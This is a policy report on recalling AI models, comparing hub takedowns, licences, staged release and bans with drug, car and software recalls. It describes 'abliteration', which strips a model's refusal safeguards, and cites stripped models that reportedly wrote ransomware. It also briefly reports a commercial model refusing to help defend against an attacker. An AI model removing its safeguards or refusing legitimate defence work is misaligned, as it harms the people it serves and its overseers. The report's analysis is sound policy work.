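| Remove the files | The developer for its own page; hubs such as Hugging Face for other people's uploads | Most new downloads by casual users, but no existing copies |
| Ask hosts to stop serving the model | Cloud companies and inference services, which run models for paying customers | Possibly most use of the largest models, but little use of small ones |
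| Revoke or change the licence | Users who worry about legal risk | Mainly large companies, and often only for future versions |
| Send copyright notices | Hubs and websites that follow copyright law | Many public copies of leaked weights, but few private ones |
| Warn users | Hubs, software suppliers and businesses that know which model they run | Careful organisations; almost no malicious users |
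| Release a safer successor | Users who choose to switch | Perhaps most ordinary use within months, if the new model is better |

### Removing the files

Speed matters most when withdrawing an open-weight model, but even a few hours can be too long. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, a Microsoft safety board has to approve every model before publication. The company therefore withdrew WizardLM-2 over a missed procedure rather than a known danger, which may be why nobody tried very hard to remove the other copies. The cloud service Featherless, in *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated*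 (2024), lists a version dated five weeks after the withdrawal that somebody had modified to refuse fewer requests.

In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, almost two years after the model's public release. Runway gave no explanation. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the model's training dataset and had recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. The deletion broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, but volunteers soon posted an identical copy elsewhere on Hugging Face, and the model's many derivatives stayed online.

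A hub can also remove models that other people have uploaded. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration finds and disables the small part of a model's internal machinery that makes it refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November. Other people had also uploaded abliterated versions that were still there, including one that had reportedly produced working ransomware in tests. In July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

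Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for hacking, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers it different to give everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

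Policing a hub is easier than one might expect from the number of models it hosts. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. A hub could therefore cover most downloads by checking that small share, though an attacker needs only one obscure version that nobody has checked.

### Asking hosts to stop

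When a company stops offering an open-weight model as an online service, its customers lose access to it as quickly as they would to an API model.

To withdraw a model, a host must first identify it among the models it serves. OctoAI, a cloud service, had started offering WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the service listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". A host asked to stop serving "WizardLM-2" could easily overlook such a listing. OctoAI kept its version available and ran the toxicity tests itself, which was arguably more useful to its customers than a sudden removal.

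Tse and colleagues describe two ways to identify renamed models. The first is to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and the second is to add to the weights a watermark that survives later changes. Neither would help detect a model that a customer loads onto a rented empty server, because the cloud company would normally have no reason to check the server.

Removing an open-weight model from one site may do little to limit its use elsewhere. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. In November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, saying it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from the public. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights. The removal made sense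 if the problem was people mistaking a developer's tool for a reference work, but it did not stop other copies from giving false answers.

Hosts matter most for the largest models. According to figures in 华尔街见闻, models with under a billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Few people own the equipment to run a trillion-parameter model, so most of its users probably depend on a host. This dependence is encouraging for a recall, because the largest models are also the most likely to be dangerous. However, compression tools are making it easier to run large models on local machines, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could buy or rent its own servers.

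### Licences and copyright notices

A developer may have given up the right to revoke a model's licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many Qwen models, grants copyright permissions that are "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The developer can put new terms on the next version, but people who have the old version can keep using and sharing it.

Other licences give the developer more control. Under the Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence, the licensor can restrict use that breaks the terms, and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A company with a legal department might switch to a newer version to comply. The clause has little practical effect on anonymous users, because the developer cannot see who is running the model.

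Chinese developers have started to tighten their terms for commercial reasons. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developer would at least learn who its largest users are, and the agreements could require those users to stop using a model on request.

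Copyright notices work best when the uploader never had permission to share the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights without permission as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Meta sent notices to sites including GitHub, which removed a tool for downloading the weights. But the torrent had no host to notify, and within weeks programmers had the smaller models running on laptops.

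Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice is protected from liability for hosting it. The uploader can object, and the site can then normally restore the file unless the copyright owner sues. An uploader of model weights could reasonably argue that the weights are not protected by copyright, because American copyright requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights. Courts have not settled the question. If the licence allows redistribution, a notice has no basis either way.

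### Warnings and successors

A warning reaches only people who know they are using the model. The House committees note that a business can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their investigators found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and that replacing one can take months. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would publicise the risks of Chinese open models while promoting American ones. Such a campaign might influence which models companies choose next, but they would not learn from it which of their suppliers already use the model.

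Hubs could send more precise warnings. Hugging Face lets developers collect users' contact details before a download, which would give the developer of a faulty model a list of people to write to. Hugging Face could also put a notice on the model's page. But a detailed warning also shows attackers what to exploit, and many people will never repair their copies.

A safer successor avoids this problem because users may adopt it without caring about the fault, but they have to want it. If it removes something they want, it needs to offer them something else. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with better performance and permission for most commercial uses, which gave people good reasons to abandon the leaked LLaMA. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, was worse at producing nudity and imitating living artists, partly because its makers had filtered the training data, and many users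 stayed with version 1.5.

### Could a law ban published weights?

A government could forbid companies to host a model, or forbid anyone to possess it. A hosting ban is much easier to enforce because it applies to a small number of identifiable companies. The TikTok law, for example, applied to app stores and hosting companies. Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies would find it hard to ignore an order from the US government, but Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, in China, and people can share models by torrent without using a hub.

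A possession ban would criminalise the 1,000 people who kept their copies but would not identify them. Such laws are more plausible for tools with no lawful purpose than for a general-purpose model that can help with both homework and hacking. In February 2025, for example, the British government announced plans to criminalise possession of AI tools designed to create images of child sexual abuse. As of October 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and relied on narrower measures such as limits on government purchasing (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Export law is little help because it excludes published material.

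In the United States, a ban would also face a free-speech challenge. The arguments go back to the 1990s, when people needed a licence to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) treated the export rules as a system of licensing before publication and ruled for him. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, but explicitly left open whether the same applies to object code. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, which ended before they ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

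Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code even though code also has a function, but said that this function matters in deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "in a direct and material way". National security can outweigh free speech, but the court sent the case back without deciding whether it did in Junger's case.

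Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases do not protect weights, which are closer to object code because people don't use them to express ideas to one another. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by several legal scholars about a Californian safety bill, agrees that the objection is weak. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are made from expression and produce expression, so courts should treat them as something close to pure speech and apply the strictest test.

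Rozenshtein allows one exception. A ban that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. Rozenshtein thinks this rarely matters, because most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights. But a recall would aim to close the cloud services too, and the objection would grow stronger the more thoroughly a ban ended the model's use.

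An ineffective ban has the opposite problem under the test in *Junger*. If thousands of copies survive abroad and on private computers, the government will struggle to show that removing the model from American sites directly reduces the harm. Its best answer would be that casual misusers rarely look beyond the main sites. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine's website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, although copies had already spread widely.

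A ban before publication could prevent much more harm, but as a prior restraint it would be even harder to defend in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. In older film censorship cases, these protections included a quick decision and prompt court review. A licensing agency that worked this way would need to have its evidence ready before a developer's release date.

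### Testing and staged release

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step before publication matters more because release is irreversible. The developer has to test the model with the changes an attacker might make, because the original safeguards may not last. The House committees estimate that someone could strip them from Z.AI's newest model for a few thousand dollars of computing time.

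Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI examined how well the model would resist tampering. It found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Other open models scored about the same, so OpenAI could argue that publishing its model would add little to the danger.

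Staged release gives the developer time to change its mind before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe a range of options between a closed API and a free download, including access for approved researchers only. The developer could begin with the API, watch for misuse, and publish the weights once it is satisfied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar tiers, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety. The API stage is the most useful for recall because the developer can end access within hours. The researcher stage is less secure because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did.

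Some safeguards can be built into the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data protects an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because the model never learns the material. However, the report describes such techniques as immature. They also seem better suited to preventing misuse for biological weapons than for hacking, since finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing one.

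Supporters of open release reply that these precautions have drawbacks too. When an attacker struck Hugging Face in 2026, a commercial model refused to help with the defence, so the company used Z.AI's open GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). An open model also keeps running when its developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the developer to stop. A European hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June might see that as an advantage. *The open weight paradox* recounts that even the Biden administration, when it drafted controls on closed weights, found that the benefits of publishing open ones "currently outweigh the risks".

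They can also point out that a recall can be useful without reaching every copy. Ordinary users get their models from a few hubs and hosts, and many would stop using a model that disappeared from them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. If a fault mostly harms the model's own users, such as dangerous medical advice, removing the model from the main sites might prevent most of the damage. Removal would do much less against a model that helps attackers, because a few surviving copies could be enough for them. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial firms in the autumn of 2026.

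Staged release by one developer also achieves little if a competitor publishes something similar. Hugging Face's autumn report puts leading open models two to five months behind closed ones with comparable scores, according to 凤凰网. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The House committees say that GLM-5.3 was comparable at building complete attacks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Software companies had those five months to find and repair flaws before a comparable model was available to everyone.

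## What drug, vehicle and software recalls teach

Makers of medicines, cars and electronics have carried out thousands of recalls, but many of the faulty products stayed in use. In some cases, owners never received the notice or ignored it. In others, nearly every owner got the repair, but it didn't work. A provider that offers a model through an API depends less on users to act, but its repairs can still fail. A developer that has published a model's weights has to worry both that users won't act on the recall and that the repair won't work.

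### Medicines

Most US drug recalls begin with the manufacturer. Its tests may show that tablets lose strength before their expiry date, or a pharmacist may report bottles with the wrong label. FDA inspectors find other problems and ask the company to act. Most companies cooperate, because the agency can ask a court to let it seize the stock if they refuse.

Companies make medicines in batches called lots and print a lot number on each package. They must also keep records of where each lot went. If a filter fails during one production run, the company can recall that run and leave the rest on the shelves. A 2013 law also requires an individual serial number on each package of most prescription drugs.

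The company then chooses the depth of the recall, meaning how far down the supply chain it goes. A recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to pharmacies, or reach patients. According to FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), the choice depends on how hazardous the product is and how widely the company has distributed it. The company writes to its direct customers, who pass the notice on. Patients may never hear about a minor fault, but a serious one usually leads to a public warning.

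The *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) from AFDO, an association of US food and drug officials, calls it a "sub-recall" when a customer passes on a recall of a product it has not changed. The distinction would be useful for AI. A cloud company that resells a model unchanged could forward the provider's notice. A company that has fine-tuned the model or built it into an app would have to run its own recall, because its customers may not recognise the original model's name.

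The FDA distinguishes recalls from "stock recovery", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines as removing a product that has not gone on sale or left the company's direct control. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was the AI equivalent of stock recovery. Shutting down a public API model would not count, even though its weights never leave the provider's servers, because the definition excludes an entire product lot once any of it is on sale or in use.

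### Effectiveness checks

An effectiveness check is a test of whether recall notices arrived and the recipients acted on them. The manufacturer, or somebody it hires, visits, telephones or writes to a sample of the businesses that received the product. FindLaw's *§ 21.7.42 Recall strategy* (2025) lists five levels:

- Level A: contact every business.
- Level B: contact more than 10% but not all.
- Level C: contact 10%.
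- Level D: contact 2%.
- Level E: make no checks.

The manufacturer also sends the FDA regular status reports. Under CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 7.53*, these state how many businesses the company notified, how many replied, how many did not, and how much of the product each one returned or corrected. The number that did not reply is particularly useful, because a company that reported only its successes could hide that many businesses never read the notice.

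An AI developer could use the same method for business customers that run their own copies of a model. Suppose it has 1,000 such customers and asks them all to delete a faulty version. A Level D check would cover 20 of them. Even if all 20 had deleted it, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of customers still had it. Checking 100 customers and finding no copies would lower that limit to about 3%. The developer would also need stronger evidence than an emailed reply, such as a record showing that the customer's servers now load a different file.

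These checks work only for customers the developer knows about. FDA's archived manual *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* says that a company may be unable to check the effectiveness of a recall that extends to individual consumers. A developer would have the same problem with people who downloaded a model anonymously.

An API provider can test for itself whether customers have lost access to a recalled model, so it could instead ask them what they did about the model's past answers. If a model had miscalculated drug doses for a month, switching it off would not correct the hospital records it had already filled in. The provider could ask each hospital whether it had found and reviewed those records.

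### Vioxx and harm that nobody notices

A recall can begin only after somebody notices the danger. Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart, which would have made Vioxx look worse than it was. The FDA added the results to the drug's label in 2002, but Vioxx stayed on sale.

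The clearest evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial Merck was running to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which could not itself protect patients' hearts. Each year, there were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 per 100 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had used it.

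David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Bern argued that the combined trial data had shown the danger by the end of 2000. Merck denied acting too late. If Jüni's group was right, better monitoring could have led to the drug's withdrawal almost four years earlier.

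Individual doctors had little chance of noticing that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug for a year might see one or two heart attacks instead of one, and many of those patients were already at risk because of their age. Voluntary reports are good at revealing unusual injuries but often miss an increase in common ones. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require further studies after a drug's approval and told it to build a system for monitoring drugs through medical records and insurance claims.

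An AI model could cause harm in the same way. Suppose 0.78% of the programs a model wrote contained a serious security flaw, and an update raised that share to 1.5%. Users would mistake the flaws for ordinary bugs, and no single conversation would look alarming. Monitoring that searches for harmful requests would miss the increase, because the requests would be harmless.

API providers can look for such harm more easily than drug companies. They can randomly split similar requests in half between the old and new versions, then compare the answers. However, they rarely learn what happened after the conversation ended, such as whether a program was hacked or a patient took the wrong dose. Hospitals and software companies have that information, so a serious monitoring system would need their help. The developer of an open-weight model usually sees neither the answers nor the consequences.

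### Vehicles

Carmakers learn of defects from owners' complaints, warranty claims, crashes and their own tests. Once a company decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must report it to NHTSA within five working days. The report covers the defect, the number of vehicles, the remedy and the events that led to the decision. Anthropic and the government still dispute the dates of the warnings and responses in the Fable 5 case. A similar filing after the shutdown would have put those dates on record.

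NHTSA tends to influence the larger recalls. Its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls in 2025, covering 31.3 million vehicles, tyres, child seats and other items. The agency influenced 123 of those recalls, which accounted for half of the items.

State registration records link each car's identification number to its current owner, even after resale. The manufacturer writes to that owner and normally offers a free repair. It then reports to NHTSA every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired, how many owners it could not reach, and how many vehicles are no longer in use.

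Manufacturers had repaired an average of 73.4% of the vehicles in recalls that began in 2024. For recalls from 2014 to 2023, the yearly average ranged from 61.5% to 73.0%. The averages were far lower for tyres, child seats and other equipment. Between 2021 and 2024, they ranged from about 5% to 57% a year, and all but one were below 40%. NHTSA's main explanation is that states keep good records of car owners. There is no comparable register for the other products.

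NHTSA has found that the length of the wait for a remedy and the age of the vehicle both affect how many owners get the repair. About 79% of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025 had a final remedy within 60 days, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Owners of the rest waited longer, in some cases more than a year.

A small Toyota air-bag recall shows how repairs slow over time. NHTSA (2026) records that Toyota had fixed 660 of 1,716 vehicles by its first quarterly report and 1,104 by the second. Toyota fixed only 30 more in the last quarter, bringing the total to 1,389, or 81%. It had failed to reach 135 owners. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that vehicle recalls never expire, so the work doesn't formally end there.

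Recalling an open-weight model is more like recalling a child seat than a car, because no register lists everyone who has one. Even if a hub had contact details for everyone who downloaded the model, those details would not cover people who got a copy from someone else. The developer would also struggle to calculate the recall's completion rate. It might know that 10,000 people had confirmed deletion, but not whether 20,000 or 2 million copies existed.

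### The Takata air bags

The largest US vehicle recall involved air-bag inflators that many manufacturers had bought from the same supplier, Takata. The inflators contained ammonium nitrate, which could degrade after years of heat and humidity and then explode with too much force, throwing metal fragments at people in the car. BTW Media (2026), citing NHTSA, reports about 67 million recalled air bags, 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 alleged injuries in the US.

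By October 2015 manufacturers had replaced only 22.5% of the air bags then under recall, partly because they were short of replacement parts. Axios (2020) reported that they had repaired 36 million by January 2020 and that about 15.9 million remained. Many of those were in older cars that the first owner had sold. In 2026 more than 4.8 million vehicles still needed the repair, according to Carfax data cited by Dealership Guy, a car-industry news site.

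NHTSA had manufacturers sort the vehicles by risk, so that replacement parts went first to those with the oldest air bags, which were the most dangerous. Some manufacturers also stopped relying on letters. According to NHTSA, they sent staff door to door and had technicians replace air bags at owners' homes. Eleven manufacturers offered home repairs.

The repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, according to NHTSA. This suggests that many owners who ignore a recall would accept a repair if somebody made it urgent and easy. An AI developer could do something similar by giving businesses a replacement that works with their existing software and sending engineers to help the most important businesses switch. People who use a model to attack others would still have little reason to replace it.

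Takata's faulty inflators also forced nineteen vehicle manufacturers to run recalls, and they competed for the same spare parts. If hundreds of companies had built products on a recalled model, they would all look for a substitute in the same week. A competing provider might not have enough computing power to serve them. A regulator could reduce the shortage by deciding in advance which users should get capacity first.

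### Vehicle repairs over the internet

A carmaker can repair some faults by sending new software to the car over the internet. According to NHTSA's annual report, manufacturers used such updates as all or part of the remedy for about 4.4 million recalled vehicles in 2025. Updates can achieve completion rates that letters to owners rarely match, but an installed update may still fail to fix the fault.

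Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars over Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla filed the recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse and sent out an update that changed the controls and warnings.

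Tesla had updated about 90% of the recalled cars by its first quarterly report. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars updated by the end of 2025, or 98.8%. This was one of the most successful large recalls on record, judged by completion rate alone.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's software update had fixed the Autopilot faults that led to its recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns about crashes after the update. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when investigators covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when driver warnings began between updated and older cars.

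Remote repairs sometimes satisfy the agency. In June 2026 it closed an investigation into power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had addressed with a software update (Quartz, 2026). That update dealt with a fairly specific electrical problem. Misuse of Autopilot is harder to correct with software because it depends on how people respond to a warning. AI safeguards resemble the Autopilot case because determined users will look for ways around them.

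### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo is an even closer parallel to an API provider, because it owns its robotaxis and can change them all without asking anyone. Its school-bus recall involved 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the sequence:

- Mid-September 2025: Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its vehicles predicted what other road users would do.
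- 22 September: A vehicle slowed for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. This was the first known case.
- October: Engineers traced the fault to an older feature that kept vehicles from blocking buses. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes decided it was in the way and should move.
- 30 October: A safety committee approved an urgent fix.
- 5–17 November: Waymo installed the fix on every affected vehicle.
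- 2 December: Its safety board decided to conduct a formal recall, which it filed eight days later.

Waymo repaired its whole fleet in 12 days and had no owners to notify. Few car recalls come close to this. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Federal crash investigators at the NTSB are also examining incidents from January 2026.

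In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet established the causes. Closer attention from schools and more driving could explain some of the later reports, but the update may also have been too narrow.

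The fault is a warning for AI developers. The feature that avoids blocking buses had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed the software's prediction method. A test of that method alone might have shown an improvement, but the danger appeared only when the two parts worked together near a school bus.

Waymo's later recalls followed a safer order, restricting driving first and fixing the fault afterwards. On 20 April 2026 an empty vehicle drove into a flooded road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive, while it worked on a permanent fix. In May, seven vehicles entered freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*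 (2026).

An AI provider could do the same by switching off the dangerous function first. If an agent starts deleting customers' files, the provider could block it from changing files but let it keep answering questions while engineers look for the cause. This works only if the provider can separate the function from the rest of the service. A jailbreak that works through ordinary text would be harder to contain this way.

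### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, and some of the phones soon caught fire. It replaced them with phones whose batteries came from another supplier, but some of those caught fire too. Samsung later found that the two batteries had unrelated faults. In October it ended production, and the US recall grew to about 1.9 million phones. Owners could get a refund or a different phone.

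Samsung had reason to think the replacement battery was safe, because it came from another factory, but it failed too. An AI provider choosing a fallback model may similarly assume that an older model is safe because nobody has reported the same fault in it, when nobody has checked for it.

Phone companies knew who many of the owners were, and Samsung could also send messages to the phones. By early December, owners had returned more than 93% of the US phones. For the rest, Samsung prepared an update that would stop the battery from charging. It had already used updates in several countries to limit charging to 60%.

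The US phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute the final update and waited until January, because it did not want to leave customers unable to call for help during the holiday travel season. Samsung thought the fire risk outweighed this concern, and both companies had a reasonable case.

A company could disable an AI model in the same way if the model was built into a phone or a program that accepts automatic updates. The update would probably disable the model only in that product, leaving separate copies of the weights in use. Owners can also block updates, as some Note 7 owners tried to do.

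### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows how an emergency update could do more damage than the problem it was meant to solve. CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows machines running Falcon, its security program, which many large organisations use. The file was meant to help Falcon recognise a new method of attack. It required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed.

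CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file from one machine at a time. By 25 July, CrowdStrike said about 97% of the affected program's Windows installations were working again.

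A bug in the company's automatic checker caused it to approve the file. CrowdStrike also sent this type of file to all customers at once, even those that had chosen to delay new versions of the program. If it had begun with 1% of the 8.5 million machines and stopped when they crashed, the outage would have hit about 85,000. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

An AI provider that rushes out a new filter could make a similar mistake. A filter that mistakes every medical question for a request for poison and blocks it could disable hospital software around the world within minutes. The provider should try the filter on a small share of traffic first, even if most users keep the faulty version for another ten minutes. The delay is harder to justify if attackers are already exploiting the fault, but the provider still needs a tested way to reverse the change.

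Unlike CrowdStrike, API providers could remove a faulty filter without repairing customers' computers, because the filter would be on their own servers. They could not undo any harm it did before then.

### Slow security patches

Software companies release a patch when they discover a security flaw, but customers often wait to install it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later. The attack still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England.

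Companies have good reasons to hesitate before installing a patch, since it can break other software and may require shutting down a system that people need. But attackers often move much faster than companies do. Verizon's 2024 data-breach report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using.

Some organisations don't know they have the faulty software. Log4j, the component that contained the Log4Shell flaw, was hidden inside thousands of other products. Almost two years after the flaw became public, the software company Sonatype found that nearly a quarter of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, although safe versions were free and just as easy to download.

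The response to the Log4j flaw is probably the best guide to how users would respond to a corrected open-weight model. Many careful companies would switch within weeks, while others would keep the old version because their product depended on it or because they didn't know they were using it. An AI model may take longer to replace than Log4j because a new version can change the tone, length and accuracy of every answer, so users would have more to test.

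Software developers increasingly keep a list of the components in each product, called a software bill of materials. A similar list for AI could name each model, its version and the model it came from. A company could then check in a few minutes whether it uses a recalled model, though it would still have to remove the model.

### How well the comparisons hold

| | Medicines | Vehicles | Software and devices | AI models |
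|---|---|---|---|---|
| What usually starts a recall | Quality tests, complaints, inspections | Complaints, warranty claims, crashes | Failures, security research | Misuse monitoring, outside testing, complaints |
| How makers trace the product | Lot numbers and distribution records | Identification numbers and owner registers | Serial numbers, accounts and version numbers | API: customer accounts. Open weights: file hashes, but no register of holders |
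| How users find out | Notices passed down the supply chain; public warnings | Letters to registered owners | Messages on the device, or an update | API: emails and error messages. Open weights: notices on hubs |
| How makers measure completion | Effectiveness checks and counts of returned products | Share of vehicles repaired | Share of devices returned or updated | API: test requests on every route. Open weights: checks on known users only |
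| What users get | A refund or another medicine | A free repair, replacement or refund | A patch, refund or replacement | API: another model, and perhaps a refund. Open weights: a corrected version |

The lot number on a drug has no real equivalent in AI. A model's version name or hash identifies the file, but all copies of that file are the same. Any defect is in all of them, so the developer cannot recall a bad batch and leave the good ones in use.

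Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault in them affects every copy at once. A car recall may cover 100,000 vehicles because a few thousand have a bad part and the manufacturer cannot tell which. By contrast, Waymo estimated that its school-bus fault was present in all 3,067 vehicles. Repairing the most dangerous items first, as in the Takata recall, still has some use, but the order would depend on what each copy does. A hospital's copy might need replacing before a game developer's.

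Identical copies also make testing easier. An investigator needs only one copy to study a fault that affects millions of users, whereas a drug inspector may have to test many lots. But a model can answer safely thousands of times before it gives a dangerous answer. If a fault appears once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A few hundred clean tests of a repaired model are therefore very weak evidence that a rare fault is gone.

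Repairing an AI model can also have wider effects than replacing a car part. Replacing an air bag should not affect the brakes, but further training to make a model refuse hacking requests can make it refuse ordinary programming questions as well. The Waymo case shows that vehicle software already has this problem. After a repair, a provider should repeat its general tests, including those for abilities that seem unrelated to the repair, and keep monitoring the model after it returns to service.

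Medicine is a better comparison than cars for what users lose when an API model is recalled. A car owner usually gets the same car back in working order. A patient whose medicine is withdrawn needs a different one, which may not work as well, and API users likewise need a different model.

The vehicle recall rule that the manufacturer pays for the remedy could still apply to AI. If a provider had to cover the extra cost of a substitute for a limited time, customers would have a reason to cooperate with the recall, and the provider to test more carefully before release. It would be harder to ask the same of a small developer that had given its model weights away.

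## Contesting an order, and the recall laws now proposed

A carmaker that disputes a safety recall can respond to NHTSA's evidence before the agency makes its final decision. In June 2026, Anthropic had an afternoon of telephone calls before it received a letter with an order that took effect immediately. To challenge the order, it had to either shut off both models first or risk prosecution. It chose to comply and negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, then dropped the case when the models became available again.

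### Licences and appeals inside the agency

The June order was formally a licence requirement, so the most direct response was to apply for a licence. The export regulations give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The applicant has to say who will receive the item, which is harder for a public chatbot than for a shipment of machine tools. Anthropic would also have faced the presumption of denial under section 744.22.

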